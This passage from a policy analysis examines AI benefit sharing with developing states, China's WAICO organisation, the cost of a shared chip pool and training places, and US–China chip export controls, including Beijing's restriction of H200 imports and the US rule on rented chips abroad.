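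Supporters can also argue that the conditions protect third parties. Few people think a state is entitled to buy plutonium without inspections, because an accident or a bomb would hurt its neighbours. If advanced AI could cause comparable harm, a seller's safeguards would protect people outside the buying country, including those in other developing countries. This argument requires the conditions to match the danger, and O'Keefe himself notes that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. It would support a rule against secret training runs, but not a demand that a country buy its telephone networks from American allies.

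A country's ability to meet the conditions also matters. A state with no AI regulator and few qualified engineers might fail a review simply because it is poor. Ho and colleagues propose that an international body help governments implement the standards, partly because future rules may cut off places with weak AI governance. With such help, failing a review would more often reflect a government's choice.

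The complaint about unequal rules is harder to answer. The nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons, and many members believe the five have ignored their promise to work towards disarmament. MIRI's treaty is fairer in that its ceiling on training would also bind the United States and China, but less fair in that those two would each have a veto over the rules, while other members would have only whatever voice the council allowed them. O'Keefe would let the recipients help shape the whole package from the start. They would probably ask for more benefits and lighter duties, and rich members would have to decide how much of that to accept.

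## Training, money and computing for developing states without safety duties

If recipients helped to design an access club, as O'Keefe proposes, some would ask why its benefits should come with safety duties. Many governments and development advocates think rich states should help poorer ones with AI because it raises incomes and gives those countries more control over a technology they will depend on. They object to making this help conditional on obeying rules that others wrote. Their objection is moral, but it also points to a practical problem for an AI agency, since a state that can get training and computing without inspectors has less reason to accept them. China founded WAICO largely on this view of aid, and by its own count 38 states had signed up within four months.

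### Why states share AI

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for benefit sharing into economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics. The growth motive starts with the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty. At the current rate of progress, about 590 million people still would in 2030. AI could speed up that progress, but people in rich countries may gain sooner because they have more computers and better internet connections. Automation could also erode many poor countries' main trading advantage, cheap labour. Aid would partly compensate for that loss, and it seems harsh to make countries that lose from a technology sign a safety treaty before they get any help with it.

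Self-determination means that a country can develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs, without undue outside control. Self-determination is harder to provide than growth. A free subscription to an American model might make a health ministry in Senegal more productive but also more dependent on an American company. That would be a success if the main goal were growth, but someone who cares about self-determination might prefer a weaker model that Senegalese engineers can run and change themselves.

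A sponsor with a geopolitical motive wants something in return, such as votes, customers or help in enforcing export controls. Safety duties also count as a return, even though they may benefit the whole world. Dennis and colleagues call the other two motives altruistic and warn that heavy conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use only the provider's cloud services, could defeat them. They also mention that technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, often included patent and licensing terms that kept recipients from adapting green technology to local conditions.

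The self-determination argument is much stronger against those commercial conditions, which protect a supplier's business, than against safety duties, which protect third parties and leave a country free to do nearly everything else. It still has some force against safety duties, because a government that needs foreign approval for a large training run has given up a decision it used to make itself.

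Conditions would also often achieve very little in practice, because these countries have so little to inspect. If donors withheld scholarships from Zambia until it passed an AI law, they would delay the education of the people who could write and enforce it.

Supporters of conditions can reply that parliaments pay more readily for security than for charity, so a fund with no link to safety might be smaller. They can also argue that an agency needs something to offer in return for safety commitments, because it can only threaten states that already have everything they want from it. This argument is weak when the aid is a two-week course but much stronger when it is thousands of chips.

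### What sponsors could share

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into AI resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. Of the three, resources do the most for self-determination. They include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods.

People can get access to AI through applications, connections to a company's servers, or models that anyone can download. Providing access is quick and needs few specialists, but it is also the kind of aid most likely to pay for something the market would supply anyway. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the main American chatbots. The exceptions were mostly China and states under American sanctions. Aid would add more by paying for data plans and local-language versions than for general access.

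Financial sharing could mean cash transfers, shares in AI companies, or a global development fund that receives part of the industry's profits. Recipients could choose how to spend the money, and some may prefer power lines to AI services. Sharing also addresses the danger that automation will move income from workers in many countries to the owners of AI in a few. But it depends on AI companies making profits and on governments being willing to tax those profits for foreigners' benefit, and both are less certain than a donation of computing time.

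Even a selfish donor has reason to share some AI tools without conditions. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. AI that spots disease outbreaks or defends networks could be shared in the same way. A donor that wants every country to detect the next pandemic early gains nothing by withholding the tool from those that refuse inspections.

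For these reasons, Dennis and colleagues suggest that sponsors who want growth could start immediately with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals, which carry little risk. They would leave more ambitious schemes to a forum that includes the intended recipients, possibly the UN's Global Dialogue.

### What developing states have asked for

Developing states have mostly asked for technology and money and have rarely offered to accept inspections in return. In Havana in September 2023, leaders of the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected technological monopolies that hold back their development. African governments adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with money from public, private and charitable sources. The African texts treat safety and ethics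 as goals for African governments and regulators to pursue themselves.

Developing states have supported both American and Chinese proposals on AI at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which means developing the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to use AI. Both passed without a vote, and the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's text. Neither resolution is binding, so a government could support both without giving anything up.

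The UN has made less progress on money. Its Global Dialogue has no grants to distribute. An advisory body recommended a global AI fund in September 2024, and later that month governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance capacity-building. In Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. Governments and companies would have to meet that target voluntarily. The IAEA's technical aid fund would take about 25 years to collect that much. Split evenly among about 130 developing countries, $3 billion would give each about $23 million.

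Developing states don't reject bargains on principle, and have bargained hard themselves when they held something that others needed. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesians were unlikely to get. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a new system in which countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, manufacturers promise part of their vaccine production in an emergency, and companies that use the virus-sharing network together contribute $28 million a year.

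This arrangement is closer to a trade between equals than the nuclear bargain is, because each side supplies something and nobody inspects the poorer side. Developing states could try a similar trade for AI by offering minerals, local-language data or access to their markets, but few have anything as hard to replace as a new virus.

### How WAICO began and who joined it

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023 and said every nation needed a seat at the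 table. Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

More countries signed in the following weeks. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By November China counted 38 members.

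| Region in SESEC's list | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
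| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

The list includes several large democracies, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, and states under heavy Western sanctions. It doesn't include the United States, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh and Mexico are missing too, so WAICO doesn't represent the whole developing world. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's population. Based on UN population figures, the share is nearer 40 percent, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population.

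Around the launch, China pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, highlights the training places.

The weather system should be cheap to run, because a trained AI weather model can produce a ten-day forecast on a single chip within minutes. Most of the remaining work is local, such as maintaining weather stations and getting warnings to villages that may have no mobile signal. China could supply forecasts to 30 countries and still save few lives in those without sirens, radio programmes or disaster officials.

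### Votes, money and duties in WAICO's agreement

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, analysed the public text of the agreement in August. Under Article 7, a quorum is two thirds of the members, and the council is to seek consensus (Magliveras, 2026). If the council can't reach consensus, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the members present and voting.

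With the 29 original signatories as members, a quorum would be 20. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could then carry a decision, but two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so the minimum is 14. The numbers could be smaller early on if few states had ratified: with 12 members, eight would make a quorum and six could decide. China has a veto at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank but would have none under this rule, so a large enough majority could outvote it. Members would rarely want to do so while China hosts the organisation and provides most of its benefits.

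The descriptions of the agreement published by China's foreign ministry and SESEC give no budget or scale of contributions. As founder and host, China will presumably pay much of the cost at first. That would make membership cheap, but the programmes would depend on decisions in Beijing.

WAICO members' duties appear to be light. SESEC lists three priorities for the organization: capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, also lists common technical standards, systems that work together, and open-source software. The agreement also promotes safe and trustworthy AI. None of these accounts mentions inspectors, a limit on training, or a rule against passing chips to outsiders.

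Membership of WAICO carries light duties, but it could still make a government dependent on Chinese companies, even one that joined to avoid dependence on American companies. If WAICO's standards follow Chinese products, members may later find it expensive to buy from anyone else. SESEC compares the organisation with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

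The WAICO agreement was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, in a decision published by Xinhua. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify, and WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. The evidence that the other 37 are committed is mostly a minister's or an ambassador's signature.

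WAICO does show that many states will join an AI organisation that asks little and offers some help. Developing states are therefore interested enough in AI governance to make time for another international body. But joining such an organisation is poor evidence that they would admit an AI agency's inspectors.

Their mixed record on nuclear inspection is a better guide. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked states to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to sites and information. Indonesia, South Africa and Kazakhstan have all brought it into force. Brazil has refused to sign it, partly to protect its enrichment technology and partly because it thinks the nuclear powers should disarm first. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. Some WAICO members might therefore accept AI inspection on suitable terms, and a few would almost certainly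 refuse.

### Competition between sponsors

The United States courts many of the same countries, but it relies more on sales. In September 2024 the State Department and eight technology companies announced the $100 million partnership that Dennis and colleagues cite as evidence of growing American interest in benefit sharing. President Trump, who took office four months later, ordered officials in July 2025 to use government loans and guarantees to promote exports of complete American AI packages, which combine chips, models, security and applications. That month his administration also closed USAID, the main American aid agency. A low-income country in debt may get more from a Chinese scholarship than from the American offer, which can greatly benefit countries with money or good credit.

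Neither sponsor asks developing states to regulate dangerous AI. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 warned that countries would turn to America's rivals if American companies didn't meet their demand. Chinese analysts describe a similar contest. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises one research institute's view that China's approach is open and inclusive, while America's depends on export controls and exclusive groups.

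Competition of this kind raises what an AI agency must offer in return for safety duties. In the invented example used for access clubs, joining places a burden of 12 points on a developing state and brings it 7.5 points of gains besides the agency's package. The package has only an even chance of being delivered, so it counts for half its value and must be worth a little more than 9 points to persuade a state with no other sponsor. If another sponsor offered 12 points' worth of the same things without duties, and with the same chance of delivery, the agency's package would have to exceed 21 points. Each point the other sponsor added would require another point from the agency. The other sponsor could win the state over with almost any offer because it asks for no duties.

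Past competition between donors suggests that lenders ask for less when a borrower has other sources of aid. In the late 1950s India obtained three large steel plants, one each with Soviet, West German and British help, without having to join either side in the Cold War. In a 2017 study of World Bank loans to African countries from 1980 to 2013, Diego Hernandez found that the bank attached about 15 percent fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in the Chinese aid a country received. Those conditions were mostly economic, however, and the bank might insist on a safety rule more firmly than on a rule about budgets.

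Competition among sponsors is good for recipients because it brings more help on easier terms and limits how far any one sponsor can interfere. It is a problem only for people who think some of the sponsors' conditions are worth having.

An agency does not have to offer more than WAICO, however, because a state can belong to both. Kazakhstan has already done something similar. It belongs to Pax Silica, and its president has praised China's leadership in establishing WAICO and said it could become a leading international institution. The calculation above assumes that the two sponsors offer the same things. If WAICO trains a country's officials and an agency supplies computing time, the country can value each in full, and the amount the agency must offer stays near 9. An agency that told members to leave WAICO would lose this advantage, because states would have to give up every Chinese benefit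 to join.

The sponsors could also agree not to compete by loosening safety conditions. Rich exporting countries made a similar agreement about subsidised loans in 1978, under the OECD, their main economic forum. It set minimum loan terms so that governments would stop outbidding one another to sell aircraft and power stations. China never joined, and talks with it about a wider arrangement stalled in 2020. For AI, Washington and Beijing might each forbid buyers to pass advanced chips to armed groups or unknown traders. Both have reason to want such a rule, and honest recipients would have to do little to comply. The two governments would find it much harder to agree on anything stricter while each thinks it can win friends by asking for less.

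### The cost of 10,000 chips and of 5,000 training places

Computing and training differ greatly in price. The estimate below is for a shared pool of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips over five years. It uses the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, and the other entries are round figures chosen for illustration.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $31,250 per chip | $313 million |
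| Network and storage | A quarter of the cost of the chips | $78 million |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | 15 megawatts at $11 million each | $165 million |
| Electricity | 15 megawatts, day and night, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $66 million |
| Staff | 100 people at $60,000 a year | $30 million |
| Repairs and spare parts | 5 percent of equipment cost each year | $98 million |
| Total | | $750 million |

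This would use up a quarter of Guterres's $3 billion target. The American partnership's entire $100 million would keep the pool going for eight months. The total is close to the cost of one commercial plan. Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced in 2025 that it would install about 12,000 Nvidia chips in several African countries, at a reported cost of up to $720 million. Doubling the price of electricity would add less than 9 percent to the bill, so a sponsor should care more about reliable power than cheap power.

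Idle chips are a bigger risk to the budget. The pool would provide 438 million chip-hours over five years, at $1.71 each if users took all of them. If the chips sat idle 40 percent of the time, each hour used would cost $2.85. Companies rented out H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, so a sponsor could instead rent a few hundred chips and add more as demand grew. India's government does something similar. It subsidises time on about 38,000 chips, most of them in private data centres, and charges researchers and start-ups 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

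Training would cost far less than the pool. China has not put a price on its 5,000 training places, but two weeks of teaching, travel and lodging might cost $5,000 per person, or $25 million in total, a thirtieth of the pool's cost. If each place were a one-year master's degree at $30,000, the total would be $150 million, a fifth of the pool's cost. Divided among about 130 developing countries, the 5,000 places come to about 38 each, or fewer than eight a year.

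Almost any government could fill eight places a year. A short course might teach an official in Lesotho to judge what a company is trying to sell her ministry, and she would need only a laptop and an internet connection to apply what she learned. Degree courses train engineers, but some of them will take better-paid jobs in Dubai or London, and they have little reason to return to a country with no computing of its own.

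The pool would mainly benefit countries that already have engineers, such as Kenya, Brazil and Vietnam. It would do the most good by running existing models. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that about 1,800 chips of a similar type generated 168 billion tokens, or word fragments, in a day. At a fifth of that output per chip, 10,000 chips could produce about 185 billion tokens a day. If a typical user needed 2,500 tokens a day, enough for several long answers, the pool could serve about 74 million people. If 37 countries divided the chips equally, each could serve two million people. That would cover nearly everyone in Lesotho but less than 1 percent of Indonesians, so a fair pool would have to allocate computing time by population or need.

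A pool of chips needs 15 megawatts of uninterrupted power. This would add very little to demand in South Africa. In Malawi, which has roughly 500 megawatts of generating capacity and frequent power cuts, the pool would use about 3 percent of capacity and need expensive backup generators. The chips could be in another country, since text is easy to send over long distances. This would help growth just as much but do less for self-determination, because the host government could interrupt the service.

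An AI model's answer of a few hundred words takes only a few kilobytes, so a slow mobile connection is enough, but the user also needs a phone, a way to charge it and money for data. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, by the ITU's estimate, and some 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity. For many of them, a power line or a mobile mast would help more than the chips or the courses.

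The case for help without duties is much stronger for training people than for a computing pool of this size. A course for officials could hardly endanger anyone, but 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the highest ceiling in the treaty proposals, in about a month. A sponsor could reduce the problem by starting with 2,000 chips, which would need nearly five months for the same run, and by having the pool's operator keep records of large jobs. The governments using the pool would take on no duties, so even states that refuse inspectors at home could take part. At the same prices, 2,000 chips and 5,000 master's degrees would cost about $300 million together.

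## How much American chips are worth to China

A developing state would welcome almost any advanced chips that a sponsor paid for, but China has been keeping out chips that its own companies want to buy. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Advocates of chip-control relief assume that China would give something in return for looser rules, and McGuire's case for maximum pressure works only if China depends heavily on American computing. The stockpile casts some doubt on both premises, though Chinese companies act as if they badly need the chips.

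### American decisions and Chinese responses

The American export controls date from October 2022. From the spring of 2025, Washington changed its policy on particular chips several times, and when it allowed sales, Beijing often discouraged purchases.

- April 2025: Washington required a licence for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and sales stopped.
- July 2025: Washington said it would allow H20 sales again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden features that could let outsiders track or disable a chip. Nvidia denied that there were any.
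- August 2025: Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, above all for government work.
- September to November 2025: The regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Beijing also told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.
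- December 2025: Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government.
- January 2026: Chinese customs officials said the H200 could not enter. Later that month China agreed to import several hundred thousand, but buyers then pulled back, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.
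- March 2026: American officials discussed a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, which would also count similar chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD (Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) describes the plan).
- May 2026: Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. None had arrived, because Beijing had told companies to pause their orders, as The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports.
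- July 2026: Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments were "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, covers the hearing).
- August 2026: ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).
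- September to early November 2026: China continued to block bulk deliveries, and the stock in Hong Kong grew.
- 19 November 2026: An American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

Reports differ on how many H200 chips Washington has allowed China to buy. The limit of 75,000 per buyer implies a total of about 750,000, but Deccan Chronicle, citing the Financial Times, reports that some companies may buy up to 100,000 each. Either way, China's own limit was tighter than Washington's in 2026, and it has admitted only a small share of the chips allowed. If five companies had received 10,000 chips each by November, the total would be 50,000, less than 7 percent of 750,000.

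### Why Beijing holds the chips back

Beijing has reasons to refuse chips that would help its companies. Huawei and other domestic designers need sales to fund better products, and a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to settle for theirs. Officials also worry about depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, as it did with the H20. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave them more reason to worry in July 2025, when he said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

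China's suspicion of backdoors may be partly a pretext, but American lawmakers have given it some basis. When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, it cited their calls for location tracking in exported chips, which the pending Chip Security Act could require. Tracking would make it safer for Washington to ease export controls, and an AI agency's inspectors could use it too, but it would also give Beijing another reason to reject the chips.

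China is rationing the H200, however, rather than rejecting it. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had told companies they could get limited quantities for training AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. Purchases need approval from the state planning agency, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*.

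This policy makes sense if the first imported chips help China much more than later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 100,000 H200s are worth 10 points to the Chinese state, the second 100,000 are worth 7, and the third 100,000 are worth 4, because companies do their most important training first. Suppose the state also loses 5 points for every 100,000 imported chips, because domestic makers lose sales and China becomes more dependent. Beijing would admit 200,000 chips, gain 17 − 10 = 7 points, and stop there. A licence for 750,000 chips would be worth no more to Beijing than a licence for 200,000.

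B in the joining condition is the inducement's value to the government, so the relevant figure is the state's 7 points, not what ByteDance would pay. Washington has also already issued these licences without asking for any safety duties in return, so it could now use them in a bargain only by threatening to revoke them.

Beijing may also be feigning disinterest in the H200 to bargain for something better. Before the May summit, observers expected China to ask for relief on chipmaking equipment, as The Next Web notes. But Beijing has held back the H200 for most of a year, which is a long time to feign disinterest when doing so hurts its largest technology companies. It also began supporting domestic chipmakers well before the H200 was on offer.

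### What Chinese companies would pay

Chinese companies have been much keener on American chips than their government has. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, but it is among the strongest that American rules let the company sell to China without difficulty.

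The orders probably exaggerate demand. One source told Reuters that Nvidia had warned partners they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for, and buyers who expect such a small share tend to order more than they need. If Nvidia delivered that share, the three companies would receive roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion. It is also unclear whether Beijing would let the cards in, given its treatment of the RTX Pro 6000D.

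Prices on the unofficial market are better evidence because they are what buyers actually pay. A person familiar with the market told Reuters that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, and one with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Higher memory prices worldwide may explain part of the increase. The market is also small, so these prices reflect what the most desperate buyers will pay, and they would fall quickly if Beijing released the chips stocked in Hong Kong.

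In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling on this scale suggests that Chinese buyers had no good legal substitute.

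The laboratories that train frontier models want the newest chips most. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was looking for more Blackwell chips in July for a model much larger than its last one. American rules prohibit selling it these chips in China, so it needed computing abroad or someone willing to break the rules.

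### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally train models on Blackwell chips by renting them in another country, and many did so in Southeast Asia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says its new rule should stop companies from getting around existing controls in this way.

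The rule targets remote access to chips by controlling their supply. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies, including companies abroad with a Chinese parent. The seller of the chips, or an operator that later changes how it uses them, has to apply for the licence.

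"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed in the inspection example. So a Chinese start-up can still rent enough chips to adapt an existing model, but a frontier laboratory can't rent enough at one site to train a competitive new one.

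Splitting work between sites would not help much, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a company that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that plans to keep its old chips and find other suppliers.

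The first reports suggest that the rule is hurting Chinese laboratories. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Beijing laboratory, had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but one person said the rule could delay it into 2027.

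This evidence is useful but not very strong. The sources are anonymous, and the Moonshot forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose. Moonshot might want to alarm Beijing into releasing H200s, although a company that needs investors gains nothing by admitting it will fall behind. Z.AI's model had already been delayed before the rule took effect because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

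Z.AI has also found ways to use less computing power. On 23 November it released a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and said a new design let it match models roughly three or four times as large. If other laboratories can do the same, losing a rented chip will matter less to them.

The Business Times reported that the price of renting an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centres began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The 7 percent fall suggests that Chinese tenants made up a noticeable part of demand, though rental prices also change for other reasons.

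Rented chips suit Beijing better than imported ones. Chinese officials wanted ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to reserve the home market for domestic chipmakers. Hong Kong has too few data centres and perhaps too little electricity to house them all, as now Finance points out. The new American rule therefore blocks an arrangement that suited both Chinese companies and their government, and both would benefit from relief.

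### How far Chinese chips can replace American ones

Huawei's best widely available chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, came fairly close on paper to the H100, an older Nvidia chip. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, puts it at about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly 80 percent of the H100's speed. Its memory delivers 3.2 terabytes a second, two thirds of the 4.8 terabytes of Nvidia's H200. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them in one system, which uses more electricity and makes faults more frequent.

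Peak speed overstates how useful Chinese chips are, because developers have spent well over a decade building software for Nvidia's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. Beijing's import policy in 2026 makes the same split between training and running models.

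The quantity gap is much larger than the quality gap. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls deliberately assumes very high Huawei output: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. After accounting for each chip's performance, it puts Huawei's total computing power at about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows faster and its new chips improve more.

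Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reaches a similar result by looking at the supply of high-bandwidth memory. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

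The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but neither is precise. Outsiders do not know Huawei's stocks or how many of its chips are faulty. Analysts can also count a 910C as one chip or two, because it joins two older 910B processors. Both estimates leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describes Huawei's plan to roughly double output in 2026, using manufacturing technology about two generations behind Nvidia's.

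A comparison with Nvidia's worldwide sales can also make China look weaker than it is, because China has to supply only itself. The stock in Hong Kong is a better guide to scale. By peak speed, 600,000 H200s equal about 750,000 Ascend 910Cs, slightly more than the 700,000 at the top of the range of 2025 output estimates that Rhodium Group cited. Beijing is therefore holding back roughly as much computing power as Huawei may have made in all of 2025, which suggests that it cares about more than computing power.

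### Memory and equipment

Easing restrictions on memory would fit Beijing's aims much better, because foreign memory helps Huawei finish more of its own chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, the Shanghai company that manufactures Huawei's processors, could process 60,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis concluded that the real shortage was in high-bandwidth memory.

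Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If Washington licensed eight million stacks, and SMIC could make enough processors, Huawei could finish a million more 910Cs. Their combined peak speed would equal that of about 800,000 H100s, more than that of all the H200s in Hong Kong. Chinese companies would get computing power, and the state would get a bigger domestic supplier. However, a licence would not guarantee delivery, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and American chip designers often buy it a year or more ahead.

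The evidence that Beijing wants this relief is dated, since RANE reported in August 2025 that China was asking for looser memory rules. Wccftech, a hardware news site, plausibly attributes the request to Chinese memory makers' lack of machines for turning ordinary memory into high-bandwidth memory. It also relays a SemiAnalysis prediction that China could make a fairly advanced version by 2026. Huawei says one of its newer chips, the Ascend 950, uses memory of its own design. But making millions of stacks is harder than making a small number, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to narrow only as Chinese production grows through 2030.

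Chipmaking equipment could be worth even more to the state, because China could use it to make better processors and memory for many years. SMIC still uses an older manufacturing process, largely because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and are sold only by ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

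Even here, Beijing would probably welcome the machines China cannot yet build and restrict the rest. Chinese companies make many of the simpler machines, and foreign competitors would take customers from them, as Nvidia would from Huawei. Reuters reported that same month that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Internet companies such as Tencent would see little benefit for years, so they would have no strong reason to lobby for this kind of relief.

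### Which forms of relief still have value

Relief is worth most to the Chinese government where China has no good substitute and foreign supply would not displace a domestic company. The ratings below are rough judgements on that basis.

| Relief | Value to Chinese companies | Value to the Chinese state | How long the value might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| More H200 licences | High for internet companies | Close to nothing while Beijing leaves existing licences unused | Already mostly gone |
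| Blackwell chips | Very high for AI laboratories | Some, for a limited number used in training | One or two years, until newer chips replace them |
| Rented chips abroad | Very high for AI laboratories | Moderate | Until China has plenty of good training chips, probably not before 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | High for Huawei | High | Until Chinese makers produce enough, perhaps 2028 to 2030 |
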